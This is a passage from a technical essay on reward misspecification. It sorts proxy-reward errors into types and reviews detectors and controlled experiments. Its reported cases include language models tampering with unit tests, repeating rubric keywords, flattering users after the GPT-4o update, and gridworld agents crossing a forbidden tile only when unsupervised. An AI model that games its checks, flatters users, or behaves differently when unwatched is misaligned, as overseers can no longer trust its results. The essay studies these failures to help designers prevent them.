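In two dimensions, the outcome depends on the angle φ between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the face, and the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward leans away from the direction of sliding, sliding lowers it when θ is larger than φ. With φ = 10° and θ = 15°, each unit of sliding raises the proxy reward by sin 10°, or 0.17, and lowers the true reward by sin 5°, or 0.09. With θ = 5°, the true reward would rise by 0.09 instead. The angle φ shrinks as training moves the point from face to face, so the true reward is more likely to fall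 later in training.

This explains why the true reward can rise and then fall, but not why it can drop suddenly. As the point slides, the true reward changes direction abruptly at each new face, but its value never jumps. A jump appears when we compare fully trained agents, because a slight rotation of the proxy can make a different corner the best, as in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Karwowski and colleagues write that the policy then "snaps to a different endpoint".

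Karwowski and colleagues rotated the reward, but their account can be extended to the 2022 study, which kept each reward fixed and changed the network. A larger network can learn more of the possible policies than a small one, so the best one available can switch as the network grows, just as it switched among the three policies in the weight example.

In the earlier example with 21 cars, suppose that merging always gives a mean speed of 23.8 m/s and a mean commute of 42 seconds. Suppose also that blocking the ramp always gives a mean commute of 64 seconds, but that the mean speed it gives is higher with larger networks.

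| Network | Mean speed if it merges | Mean speed if it blocks | Behaviour with the higher proxy reward | Mean commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 23.8 m/s | 22.5 m/s | Merge | 42 s |
| Small | 23.8 m/s | 23.3 m/s | Merge | 42 s |
| Large | 23.8 m/s | 24.1 m/s | Block | 64 s |
| Largest | 23.8 m/s | 25.7 m/s | Block | 64 s |

The commute jumps by 22 seconds between the second and third networks, while the proxy reward rises by only 0.3 m/s. At the exact size where the two behaviours earn the same proxy reward, switching between them wouldn't make that reward jump. Pan and colleagues write that the proxy reward rises rapidly at their thresholds, which fits better with a new behaviour becoming learnable all at once, or with network sizes so far apart that a steady rise looks like a jump.

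Insulin dosing has no such pair of separate behaviours, so larger networks can move gradually towards more expensive treatment. The insulin and speed proxies are both ontological mismatches, but the insulin proxy failed gradually and the speed proxy failed suddenly. The type of error can't explain this difference, but the spacing of the available behaviours can. The lane-change proxy, which is a misweighting, also failed suddenly.

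### Whether the geometry depends on type

The conditions for a fall involve the angle between the rewards and the shape of the set of policies, but not the type of error. This fits the earlier point that rewriting a reward can change the type of error without changing the reward's values.

Type can still matter indirectly, by limiting the angle. Suppose the true reward is the sum of two terms that are perpendicular and equally long in this space. Halving one weight turns the reward by 18°, cutting it to a tenth turns it by 39°, and removing the term turns it by 45°. Misweighting with positive weights can't turn it any further, but a replacement quantity could point in any direction. This limit no longer holds if the terms conflict. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, dropping one turns the reward by 72°. A wrong weight is therefore riskiest when improving one term usually harms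 another, and designers also need weights most in those cases.

Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 cells and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This rate isn't comparable with the five failures in nine, because the proxies were random rather than designed to look sensible. It also includes both slow and sudden declines.

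In a separate set of random environments, a larger angle went with a larger fall, but the correlation was just 0.29, and the angle explained only about 8% of the variation. The fall also tended to begin later when the proxy was closer to the true reward, so a good proxy can pass tests on weak agents and still fail with stronger ones.

Theoretical work on language models also finds conditions that apply across the three types. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under certain conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect proxy doesn't by itself determine the curve's shape. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the outcome depends on how common very large reward errors are.

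### Criteria for calling a fall sharp

Pan and colleagues marked phase transitions with dashed red lines on their plots but gave no statistical criterion for where to place them. A stricter procedure would start by training several agents at each network size, each with a different random seed. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that running more episodes per agent can't replace training more agents, because episodes from one policy share that policy's behaviour. The paper's statistical tests therefore count each independently trained policy as a single observation.

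With three seeds at each of two sizes, the lowest two-sided p a rank test can give is 0.1, even when every true reward at one size is higher than every true reward at the other. With four seeds at each size, the lowest is 0.03. Even that p-value is too low if the experimenter picks the largest drop after looking at ten sizes, because there were nine gaps to choose from. The simplest remedy is to retrain with new seeds at the two sizes on either side of the drop and test only the new runs.

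The experimenter should also plot every policy, not just the average. Suppose the share of agents that block the ramp rises from 0 to 30%, 70% and 100% across four network sizes. The average commute rises gradually, from 42 seconds to 48.6, 57.4 and 64, even though each agent either merges or blocks. With only one seed per size, the experimenter can make the opposite mistake, because a single unlucky run can look like a sudden failure.

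Widely spaced network sizes can make a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose the true reward drops by 20 points between networks of 1,000 and 10,000 parameters. Training a network of about 3,200 parameters, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, helps to show which kind of decline it was. If it was steady, the reward will drop by about 10 points in each half of the interval. If it was sharp, nearly all of the drop will usually fall in one half. The experimenter can keep dividing that half until the differences between seeds hide any further detail.

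Measuring true reward on a continuous scale avoids the artificial cliff that a pass mark can create. Karwowski and colleagues rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then measure how far the true reward ends below its peak. They designed this measure and four others to capture a sudden drop, but the distance from peak to end doesn't show how quickly the reward fell. Scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 drop by 0.6 in total, as do scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing the largest single fall by the total drop gives 1 for the first series and a third for the second. This ratio is only meaningful if the sizes are evenly spaced, usually on a logarithmic scale.

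A sharp fall in the score may come from the reward formula rather than from a sharp change in behaviour. For example, if a penalty is zero until a hospital fills up, a small change in policy can cause a large drop in the score. The experimenter therefore needs a separate measure of behaviour, such as the share of ramp cars that merge or the day on which restrictions first tighten, and should choose it before looking at the rewards.

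By this standard, the evidence for the four phase transitions is uneven. The paper describes the change in behaviour for only two of them, the speed proxy and the COVID omission. Stopping on the ramp is clearly different in kind from merging. Tightening restrictions earlier could be a change of degree. Determining whether the date moved steadily or jumped would require several intermediate networks.

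### What the anomaly detectors caught

If a fall can come without warning, monitoring the policy's behaviour may help where extrapolating its scores doesn't. The detectors in Polynomaly compare the policy under test with a trusted one every ten steps in the traffic simulator and every day in the COVID simulator. They measure the difference between the two policies' action probabilities with either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities match. Each detector then takes either the mean or the range of these differences over a run.

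The scores below are AUROC values, the chance of ranking a problematic policy above an acceptable one (50% for guessing).

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
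| COVID, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |
| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |

The mean Jensen–Shannon detector was close to guessing on both ontological tasks and did much better on the other three. The range detector did better than either mean detector on the ontological tasks and worse on the rest.

One possible reason is that the harmful choices in the ontological cases were rare but large. A harmful COVID policy might differ from the trusted one by 0.8 on five days out of 200 and by 0.02 on the others, for a mean difference of about 0.04. A harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a higher mean, so the mean detector ranks the two wrongly. The range of the differences is 0.78 for the harmful policy and zero for the harmless one, so the range detector ranks them correctly. If this is the reason, the result depends on when a policy differs from the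 trusted one, and a misweighted proxy could produce the same pattern.

The differences also rest on only ten policies. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly and 76.2% means 16. A detector that ranked the ten policies at random would score at least 81.0% about 9% of the time.

The benchmark's second measure, the F-1 score, combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. On the misweighted merge task, all three detectors had a best F-1 score of 0.824. Flagging all ten policies without examining them gives the same score, since seven of the ten are problematic (2 × 0.7 × 1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.824). The detectors' apparent success on that task is therefore weaker than its AUROC suggests.

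Some more recent detector benchmarks are much larger but still don't settle the question. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance, including noisy observations and a stuck actuator, in a simulated moon landing. The best detector has an average AUROC of 0.874. Each run is normal until the disturbance begins a third of the way through. But a policy trained on a flawed reward may behave badly from the first step, leaving a detector no period of normal behavior to compare with.

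## Sorting reward errors in language-model training into the three types

In a driving simulator, a designer writes the reward as a formula with a few terms. When the agent is a language model, the reward often comes from a second model's judgement or from running a program, and its terms can be hard to identify. The policy is the language model, and each action is a reply to a prompt.

### Where the reward comes from

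A reward model is a network that learns to score replies from people's choices between pairs of them. In the usual method, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), designers then train the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

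A verifiable reward is one that a program computes. For code, the program runs unit tests. For mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes checkers that extract the final answer, put it in a standard form and compare it with a reference answer.

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether a reply meets each one. Rubrics suit tasks such as medical advice, where no simple program can check the reply. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores, the same form as the traffic and COVID rewards.

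### Wrong weights in rubrics and length penalties

Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point for each of three presentation criteria. A reply that gives the warning but meets none of the presentation criteria scores 2, while a reply that meets all three but omits the warning scores 3. If the designer thinks the warning matters more than all the presentation criteria together, the rubric is misweighted. Giving the warning more than 3 points corrects the ranking.

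The right weights may also differ between users. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans, compares a model trained on one set of weights with a system that keeps the original model and picks the best reply once the applicable weights are known. If the weights vary and favour different replies, the second system does better whenever the first is optimised strongly enough. The proof assumes that the second system can find the best of all the original model's possible replies, which would usually take far too much computation.

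Length penalties can also be misweighted. Models that reason before answering can write thousands of unnecessary words. A common remedy, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), is to give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct one 1 − γL, where L is the length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a model can reason for 4,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 500 tokens and be right 60% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.9(1 − 4,000γ) and 0.6(1 − 500γ), which are equal when the penalty is about 0.09 per thousand tokens. If the true penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens but the designer sets it to 0.1, short reasoning has the higher expected reward, 0.57 compared with 0.54, and choosing it lowers the true expected reward from 0.83 to 0.59.

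*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a real case, with a different penalty formula. As we would expect from misweighting, the strongest penalty, with a coefficient of 1.0, made replies much shorter, but the model improved little at its tasks. A coefficient of 0.33 kept most of the improvement and still shortened replies substantially.

The coefficient in the formula may not be the weight that training applies, though. Many training methods sample a group of replies to each prompt, subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation. If three correct replies have 400, 600 and 800 tokens, a penalty of 0.001 per token gives rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A penalty of 0.0001 gives 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. After normalisation, both sets of rewards become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so cutting the penalty tenfold has no effect on this group. *LEAD* (2026) shows that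 the coefficient cancels whenever every reply in a group is correct.

Differences in scale between reward terms can also distort their weights. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), the accuracy reward dominated training even when the length reward had the larger coefficient, because accuracy was always 0 or 1 while the length reward varied over a smaller range.

### Approval in place of quality

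On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This looks like an ontological mismatch, because the reward measured users' approval rather than the quality of the replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also sometimes favour replies that agree with them.

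Trials with a small number of users didn't reveal the problem. They relied on measures such as ratings, preferences and usage, which could have the same error as the reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together, not the ratings alone, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). That assessment describes a misweighting. Suppose an accurate reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the flattering reply wins only when approval has a weight above 0.5. The designer could correct the ranking by lowering that weight or by replacing approval with a better measure.

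Rubrics can also reward the wrong quantity. Shan and Shao describe replies that repeat a rubric's keywords without doing what the rubric asks, for example by stating that they have ensured safety. If the judge gives credit for the statement, the reward measures a claim instead of what the designer cares about.

### Tests and answer checks that cover too little

Unit tests check a program on particular inputs, although the designer wants it to work on all inputs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this scope error using 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One group of models trained on the original tests, which average about 3 per problem, and another on a newer set averaging about 105. Both groups had the same tasks, random seeds and amount of training. In the main group of runs, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the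 newer tests. Zhang audited all of these programs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The figure is below 100% because test suites also contain mistakes.

The newer tests replaced the original ones, and for 313 of 378 problems the two sets had no test in common. The comparison therefore shifts the measured domain as well as widening it.

A reward based only on the final answer leaves out the reasoning behind it. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes this limitation in a medical model that answers multiple-choice questions. The model can earn the reward with illogical or false reasoning as long as it picks the right letter, and with four options, random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Whether this is an error depends on the true reward. *Checking the Checkers* explains that a correct answer with flawed reasoning is wrongly rewarded only if the designer also wants valid reasoning.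 A doctor who plans to rely on the explanation would want valid reasoning, but someone who needs only the letter might not.

### Why the types are useful here

As in the simulators, the type of error suggests whether to reweight the terms, change what is measured or extend the coverage. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes software tasks whose tests cover too few cases. It also describes tests that check functions unrelated to the task, or that require the program's output to reproduce a typo. The designer has to replace tests of this second kind, because they measure the wrong thing and adding more of them wouldn't help.

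A designer can also classify reward errors by type before any model has exploited them. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that existing defences act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing the rubric first. To do that, the designer has to work out whether a criterion has the wrong weight, describes the wrong thing or is missing. This is practical wherever the reward consists of explicit terms, as with rubrics, length penalties and most test suites.

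### Errors that don't belong to one term

The sorting procedure fails at its second step for a reward model because there are no terms to pair. None of the network's many parameters is the weight on accuracy or tone. We could treat the whole score as a single term called approval, but then every error would be an ontological mismatch, because a reward with one term can't be misweighted. That label would not distinguish a reward model that overrates long replies from one that overrates flattery.

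A checker's error rate can also differ between outputs. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones at random, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so the checker still ranks them correctly. But a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, as Zhang points out. That program earns as much as a correct one, however low the suite's average error rate is.

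A rubric can have the right criteria and still combine them wrongly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that in a weighted sum, a reply can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Raising a weight solved this in the drug-warning example, but it doesn't always work. Suppose medical advice is useful only if it gives both the right drug and the right dose, and compare three models:

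| Model | Right drug | Right dose | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | Never | 0% |
| B | Never | Always | 0% |
| C | 40% of the time | In the same 40% | 40% |

If the two weights add up to 1, C scores 0.4 on average, while at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights puts C first. To fix this, the designer has to give credit only when a reply meets both criteria. That changes how the terms combine, not their weights, quantities or domain.

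The error may lie in the judge instead of the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the judge credits criteria that stronger judges reject from cases where the rubric omits something important. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* likewise distinguishes omitted requirements from misjudged ones. A misjudged criterion can have the right weight and wording. It counts as an ontological mismatch only if we say that the reward measures the judge's opinion instead of whether the criterion is met, but that would be true of every rubric.

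Tampering fits the types even less well. The Qwen Team's automated review of one model's attempts at software tasks found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of attempts and with the program that runs them in 8.25%. Attempts with either behaviour passed less often than average, so tampering was not a reliable way to earn reward. But when tampering does work, it changes what the reward computes, and comparing the designer's original formula with the true reward would not expose the problem. The simplest repair is to stop the model from editing the test files, which leaves the reward unchanged. Tampering could still be called a scope error, because the reward doesn't check that those files are intact.

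Even when a reward has explicit terms, one error can fit two types:

| Error | One label | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings in GPT-4o's reward | Ontological: approval replaces quality | Misweighting: the main signal has too little influence |
| Checking only the final answer | Scope: the check ignores the reasoning | Ontological: a right answer stands in for sound reasoning |
| Missing rubric criterion | Misweighting: its weight is zero | Scope: the rubric covers too few aspects of quality |

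The choice of label hardly matters for the missing criterion, which the designer has to add either way, but it affects which repair to make for the user ratings.

### A learned reward as a mixture

Gans's mixture, r = αq + (1 − α)s, describes a flawed reward model without listing its individual terms. Here, α is the share of the reward that depends on true quality, q, and the rest depends on a spurious feature, s. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty for departing from the original behaviour, and so stronger optimisation.

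Suppose a model is equally likely to write a concise reply, with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, or a padded one, with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9. If α is 0.6, the concise reply gets a reward of 0.62 and the padded one gets 0.72.

| λ | Chance of the padded reply | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
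| 0.02 | 99% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

With α above 0.7, the concise reply would earn more and stronger optimisation would improve quality.

Under the sorting procedure, the spurious feature counts as an addition. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. A reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In an audit, the reward tended to score those replies above other replies to the same problem in 76.2% of datasets. Because it didn't in the rest, a single weight on creature words would describe the error only roughly. OpenAI applied the reward only under the nerdy personality, yet such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Comparing the proxy with the true reward would not have predicted that spread.

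The same formula could also describe other types of error, because it doesn't show how s came to be rewarded. If raters mistook padding for thoroughness, the reward has an ontological mismatch, and the designer should ask them a better question. If padding accompanied quality in the replies they compared, but not in those the model later writes, the comparisons covered too few cases. This is closer to a scope error, and the designer needs more varied data.

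The model also can't be tested unless s is something we can measure separately, such as length. Otherwise, for any reward r, any measure of quality q and any α below 1, we can make the equation true by setting s = (r − αq)/(1 − α).

### Sorting by what the model exploits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, sorts failures by what the model exploits instead of by how the designer went wrong. It has four levels:

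- Feature: surface traits that tend to earn high scores, such as length, flattery or formatting.
- Representation: shortcuts that the evaluator can't tell from real work, such as invented reasoning that ends in the right answer.
- Evaluator: weaknesses in the reward model or judge, which the model learns to manipulate.
- Environment: the tests, logs and tools through which the evaluator observes the work.

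This scheme has an obvious place for tampering, which the three types lack. However, someone has to see or anticipate a model's behaviour to assign a level, whereas a designer can sometimes identify a wrong weight from the formula alone. A single reward can also lead to failures at several levels. A model trained on unit tests might memorise solutions, which is a representation-level failure, or rewrite the tests, which is an environment-level one. Different reward errors can also lead to a failure at the same level. Overlong replies are a feature-level failure whether the cause is a weak length penalty or raters who prefer long answers.

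The levels have borderline cases too. The survey classes sycophancy as feature-level, but then describes a representation-level form in which the model builds arguments for the user's beliefs and suppresses evidence against them. The survey also presents the levels as an escalation that comes with greater capability, but the classification can be useful even if some models skip a level.

### Sorting by the effect on training

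*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to whether they slow, barely affect or speed up the rise in true reward. The explanation starts from how training changes the probability of a reply. In the simplest version of their model, each reply has an adjustable score, and a higher score makes the reply more likely. That score changes at the rate

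π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the reply's current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward and V is the average proxy reward. A reply gains ground quickly if it is already common and earns more than average.

Suppose the best reply has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The model initially gives the best reply a probability of 1%, the mediocre one 19% and the others 80% in total. Under the true reward, the average reward V is −0.638, so the best reply's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.638 = 0.016 and the mediocre reply's at 0.19 × 1.438 = 0.273. The mediocre reply's score rises about 17 times as fast, and the model can get stuck on that reply for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1, V becomes −0.98. The best reply's score then rises at about 0.020, while the mediocre reply's falls. The error is beneficial because it keeps the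 model from getting stuck on the mediocre reply.

If the best reply starts at 19% and the mediocre one at 1%, the true reward already favours the best reply by 0.304 to 0.014, so the same error helps little. Shang and colleagues therefore say that the effect of a reward error depends on the initial policy. They prove that a mediocre reply can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best reply is rare enough at the start.

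An error in a reply's reward is usually benign if the reply still earns less than the initial average, because training won't favour it. It is also usually benign if the starting model hardly ever writes that reply. One exception is the best reply, which training may fail to find if its reward is too low. Overrating a bad reply is harmful if it becomes the highest-scoring one. It can also be harmful if the bad reply gets a middling score, because it then slows progress as a mediocre reply would.

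These proofs use a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite set of replies and exact calculation of each training step. A designer also needs to know the true reward and the starting model to assign the labels, so the reward formula alone isn't enough. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of faulty checkers depends mainly on how often the wrongly rewarded behaviour occurs at the start and how well it fits the true reward.

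The weak Python tests are a scope error whichever model trains on them, and the repair is to improve their coverage. Predicting their effect on training also requires estimating how often the starting model writes incorrect programs that pass the tests. Zhang found the same wrong outputs in samples taken before training began, so at least some of these programs were common enough to matter.

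## What controlled language-model experiments show for each type

Testing the three types on a language model requires a flawed reward to train on and a better one to score with, as it does in a traffic simulator. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built three pairs of flawed and true rewards. They trained three open-weight models on each flawed reward, and control models on each true reward. The hack rate is the share of outputs that earn more under the flawed reward than under the true one.

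| Task | True reward | Flawed reward | Hack rate | Hack rate of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 for staying within a word limit, otherwise 0 | 1 for exceeding the limit, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Judging two equally good replies | Highest for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 | Highest for 0.9 to Gemini's reply and 0.1 to Claude's | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Coding | 1 for passing all ten tests, otherwise 0 | 1 for passing at least one test and failing at least one, otherwise 0 | 0.59 to 0.67 | 0.11 to 0.15 |

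None of the three experiments is a clean example of a type. The length reward is the exact reverse of the true reward, which no positive weight could produce. Its correlation with the true reward is −1, so it isn't a proxy in the sense Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. A hack rate of 1.00 shows that the models learned the reward they were given, which is a much weaker finding than showing that a plausible proxy went wrong.

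The coding reward in Yan and Hewitt's experiment looks like a scope error, but it gives a correct program nothing, because a program must fail at least one test to earn it. A reward that only checked three of the ten tests would still give a correct program full marks. No program can earn both Yan and Hewitt's reward and the intended one, so these two rewards are also negatively correlated.

The judging reward comes closest to fitting one of the types, ontological mismatch, because it replaces one target with another. If g is the score for Gemini's reply, the true reward is 1 − |g − 0.5| and the flawed one is 1 − |g − 0.9|. A model that hits the flawed target exactly still has a true reward of 0.6. But if the starting model favours neither company and keeps its scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the two rewards are uncorrelated, so a designer watching that model would have no reason to use one in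 place of the other.

### A small reward model scored by a large one

Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that a designer might choose in practice. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on the scores of a reward model with only 70 million, and used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to supply the true reward. Before this training, the language model had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy with no penalty for changing the model's behaviour cut the median true reward to 9.16.

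A learned reward like this one qualifies as a proxy if it is reasonably accurate on the base policy's replies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on those replies is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. An error of 40% of the variance would guarantee a correlation of at least 0.6. The guarantee covers only the base policy's replies, and training moves the model away from those.

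A penalty for moving away from the base policy prevented most of the damage. The usual penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows with the logarithm of how much more likely a reply has become, while the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself. For a reply that training has made 10,000 times as likely, the logarithm is only about 9, so the KL penalty can fail to prevent a few strange replies. With each penalty at its best strength, the true reward was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². When another language model compared the trained models' replies with the base policy's, the five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time, while one of the five KL runs won only 12%.

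This proxy does not clearly fit any of the three types. It differs from the true reward in network size and training, and neither reward has separate terms to compare. The true reward, which is the larger reward model, is also less reliable than a measure such as commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack it too, so they did not train a language model on it as a control.

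### Rewarding partly correct answers

A designer who wants replies that meet two constraints can give half a point for each one met, or one point only for meeting both. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* treats the all-or-nothing reward as the true one, so giving half points is a reward error. Shang and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, using prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the reply with a verb.

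When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. Both rewards tended to work well when the model initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often.

The half points can lower the true reward, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the model meets the first constraint 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time, independently. It meets both in 8% of replies, and its average proxy reward is 0.45. If it learns to always meet the first constraint and never the second, its proxy reward rises to 0.5 and its true reward falls from 0.08 to zero, even though the best possible reply is the same under both rewards.

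The all-or-nothing reward also has a weakness, because the model can learn from it only when some replies succeed. If training samples eight replies to each prompt and 8% of replies meet both constraints, about half the groups contain a success. If only 0.1% of replies meet both, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a success. Shang and colleagues did find constraint pairs with very different starting rates where the half points taught both constraints quickly, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

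The error is in how the terms combine, as with the rubric for the right drug and dose, so it doesn't fit any of the three types.

### Language models in gridworlds

The purest scope error in this group is the gridworld with the yellow tile, where the proxy subtracts 30 points for crossing the tile only if a supervisor is present. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on it. Before training, the models scored near the minimum on both rewards, without the gap that appeared later. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. At 14 billion, both rewards were higher, at about 40 and 25, although those runs stopped before training had settled. In these runs, the true reward rose with training, but less than the proxy reward did.

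The gap of about 15 points is as large as it can be, because the two rewards differ only when the model crosses the tile with no supervisor present, which can happen in at most half the episodes. Both sizes therefore seem to have crossed nearly every time they were unsupervised, but they probably behaved differently under supervision. Under the rewards quoted earlier for this gridworld, a model that crossed every time could average at most 32 on the proxy. The smaller model's 25 fits that pattern. The larger model's 40 suggests that it often took the detour when supervised but crossed when unsupervised, which is the behaviour this scope error rewards. These inferences are tentative because all the figures are approximate.

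In a second gridworld, Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track, but the proxy rewards it for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. This misspecification is closer to an ontological mismatch. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step on and off a single arrow, which earned a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near zero. In a separate test, a much larger model that completed laps earned a true reward of about 48 but a proxy reward of only 24, so switching to laps would have gained the trained models little on the proxy. They found the single-arrow strategy immediately and never tried a full lap. A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

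A third gridworld is a useful check on the other two because its proxy and true rewards are identical. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point for every step. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, since ending the episode early lost fewer points than wandering. Because the proxy had no flaw, this was a training failure, but an experimenter who saw only the low true reward could easily have called it reward hacking.

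### How the true reward changes during training

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described what became the standard pattern for language models. As a model trains on a learned reward, the true reward rises smoothly, peaks and then declines. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. A weaker judge scored replies during training, and every 20 steps a stronger judge from another company scored the model on separate questions, using the full rubric. With the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%.

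| Model size (parameters) | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Every model got worse with further training, but the larger models still ended up better than the smaller ones. Varying only model size would therefore not have revealed the problem. The 2022 study found the same pattern with the Riverraid proxy for rough movement, where the true reward fell with longer training but not with larger networks.

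The decline is weak evidence about weights or coverage, because both judges used the same rubric and neither score would have reflected anything it left out. The model had learned to satisfy a lenient judge. In the late stage of the largest medical run, the weaker judge gave credit on about 40% of the criteria where the stronger judge did not, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between their scores.

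Yang and colleagues also left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, which reduced the late decline in most runs. On science questions, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out and 21.5 points with the full rubric. But the omitted criteria changed at every step, so the model trained on all of them over the whole run. A test of rubric coverage would have to leave out the same criteria throughout.

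Evidence on fixed omissions comes from a medical run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which used strong judges to limit misjudged criteria. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges from the same group of frontier models, asked to assess overall quality without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Because this compares only the untrained and trained models, it can't show whether quality fell suddenly. *Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 survey, describes another experiment in which incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while rubrics with negated criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9. The negated rubric resembles Yan and Hewitt's length reward, and neither fits any of the three types.

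Misweighting has the thinnest evidence of the three types. Yang and colleagues tried a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group of replies differs most, and it did worse than the ordinary rubric. But those weights kept changing, so the result doesn't show what a fixed wrong weight would do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that most recent methods change the criteria or how training uses them, but still combine the verdicts in a weighted sum.

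*Checking the Checkers* reports that the incomplete Python unit tests Zhang studied raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged. The wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The unsupervised tile crossing is also a scope error, but it opened a wide gap between the rewards. One likely reason is that crossing the tile is a single habit that works in every unsupervised episode, while an incorrect program that passes one set of tests is little help on the next problem.

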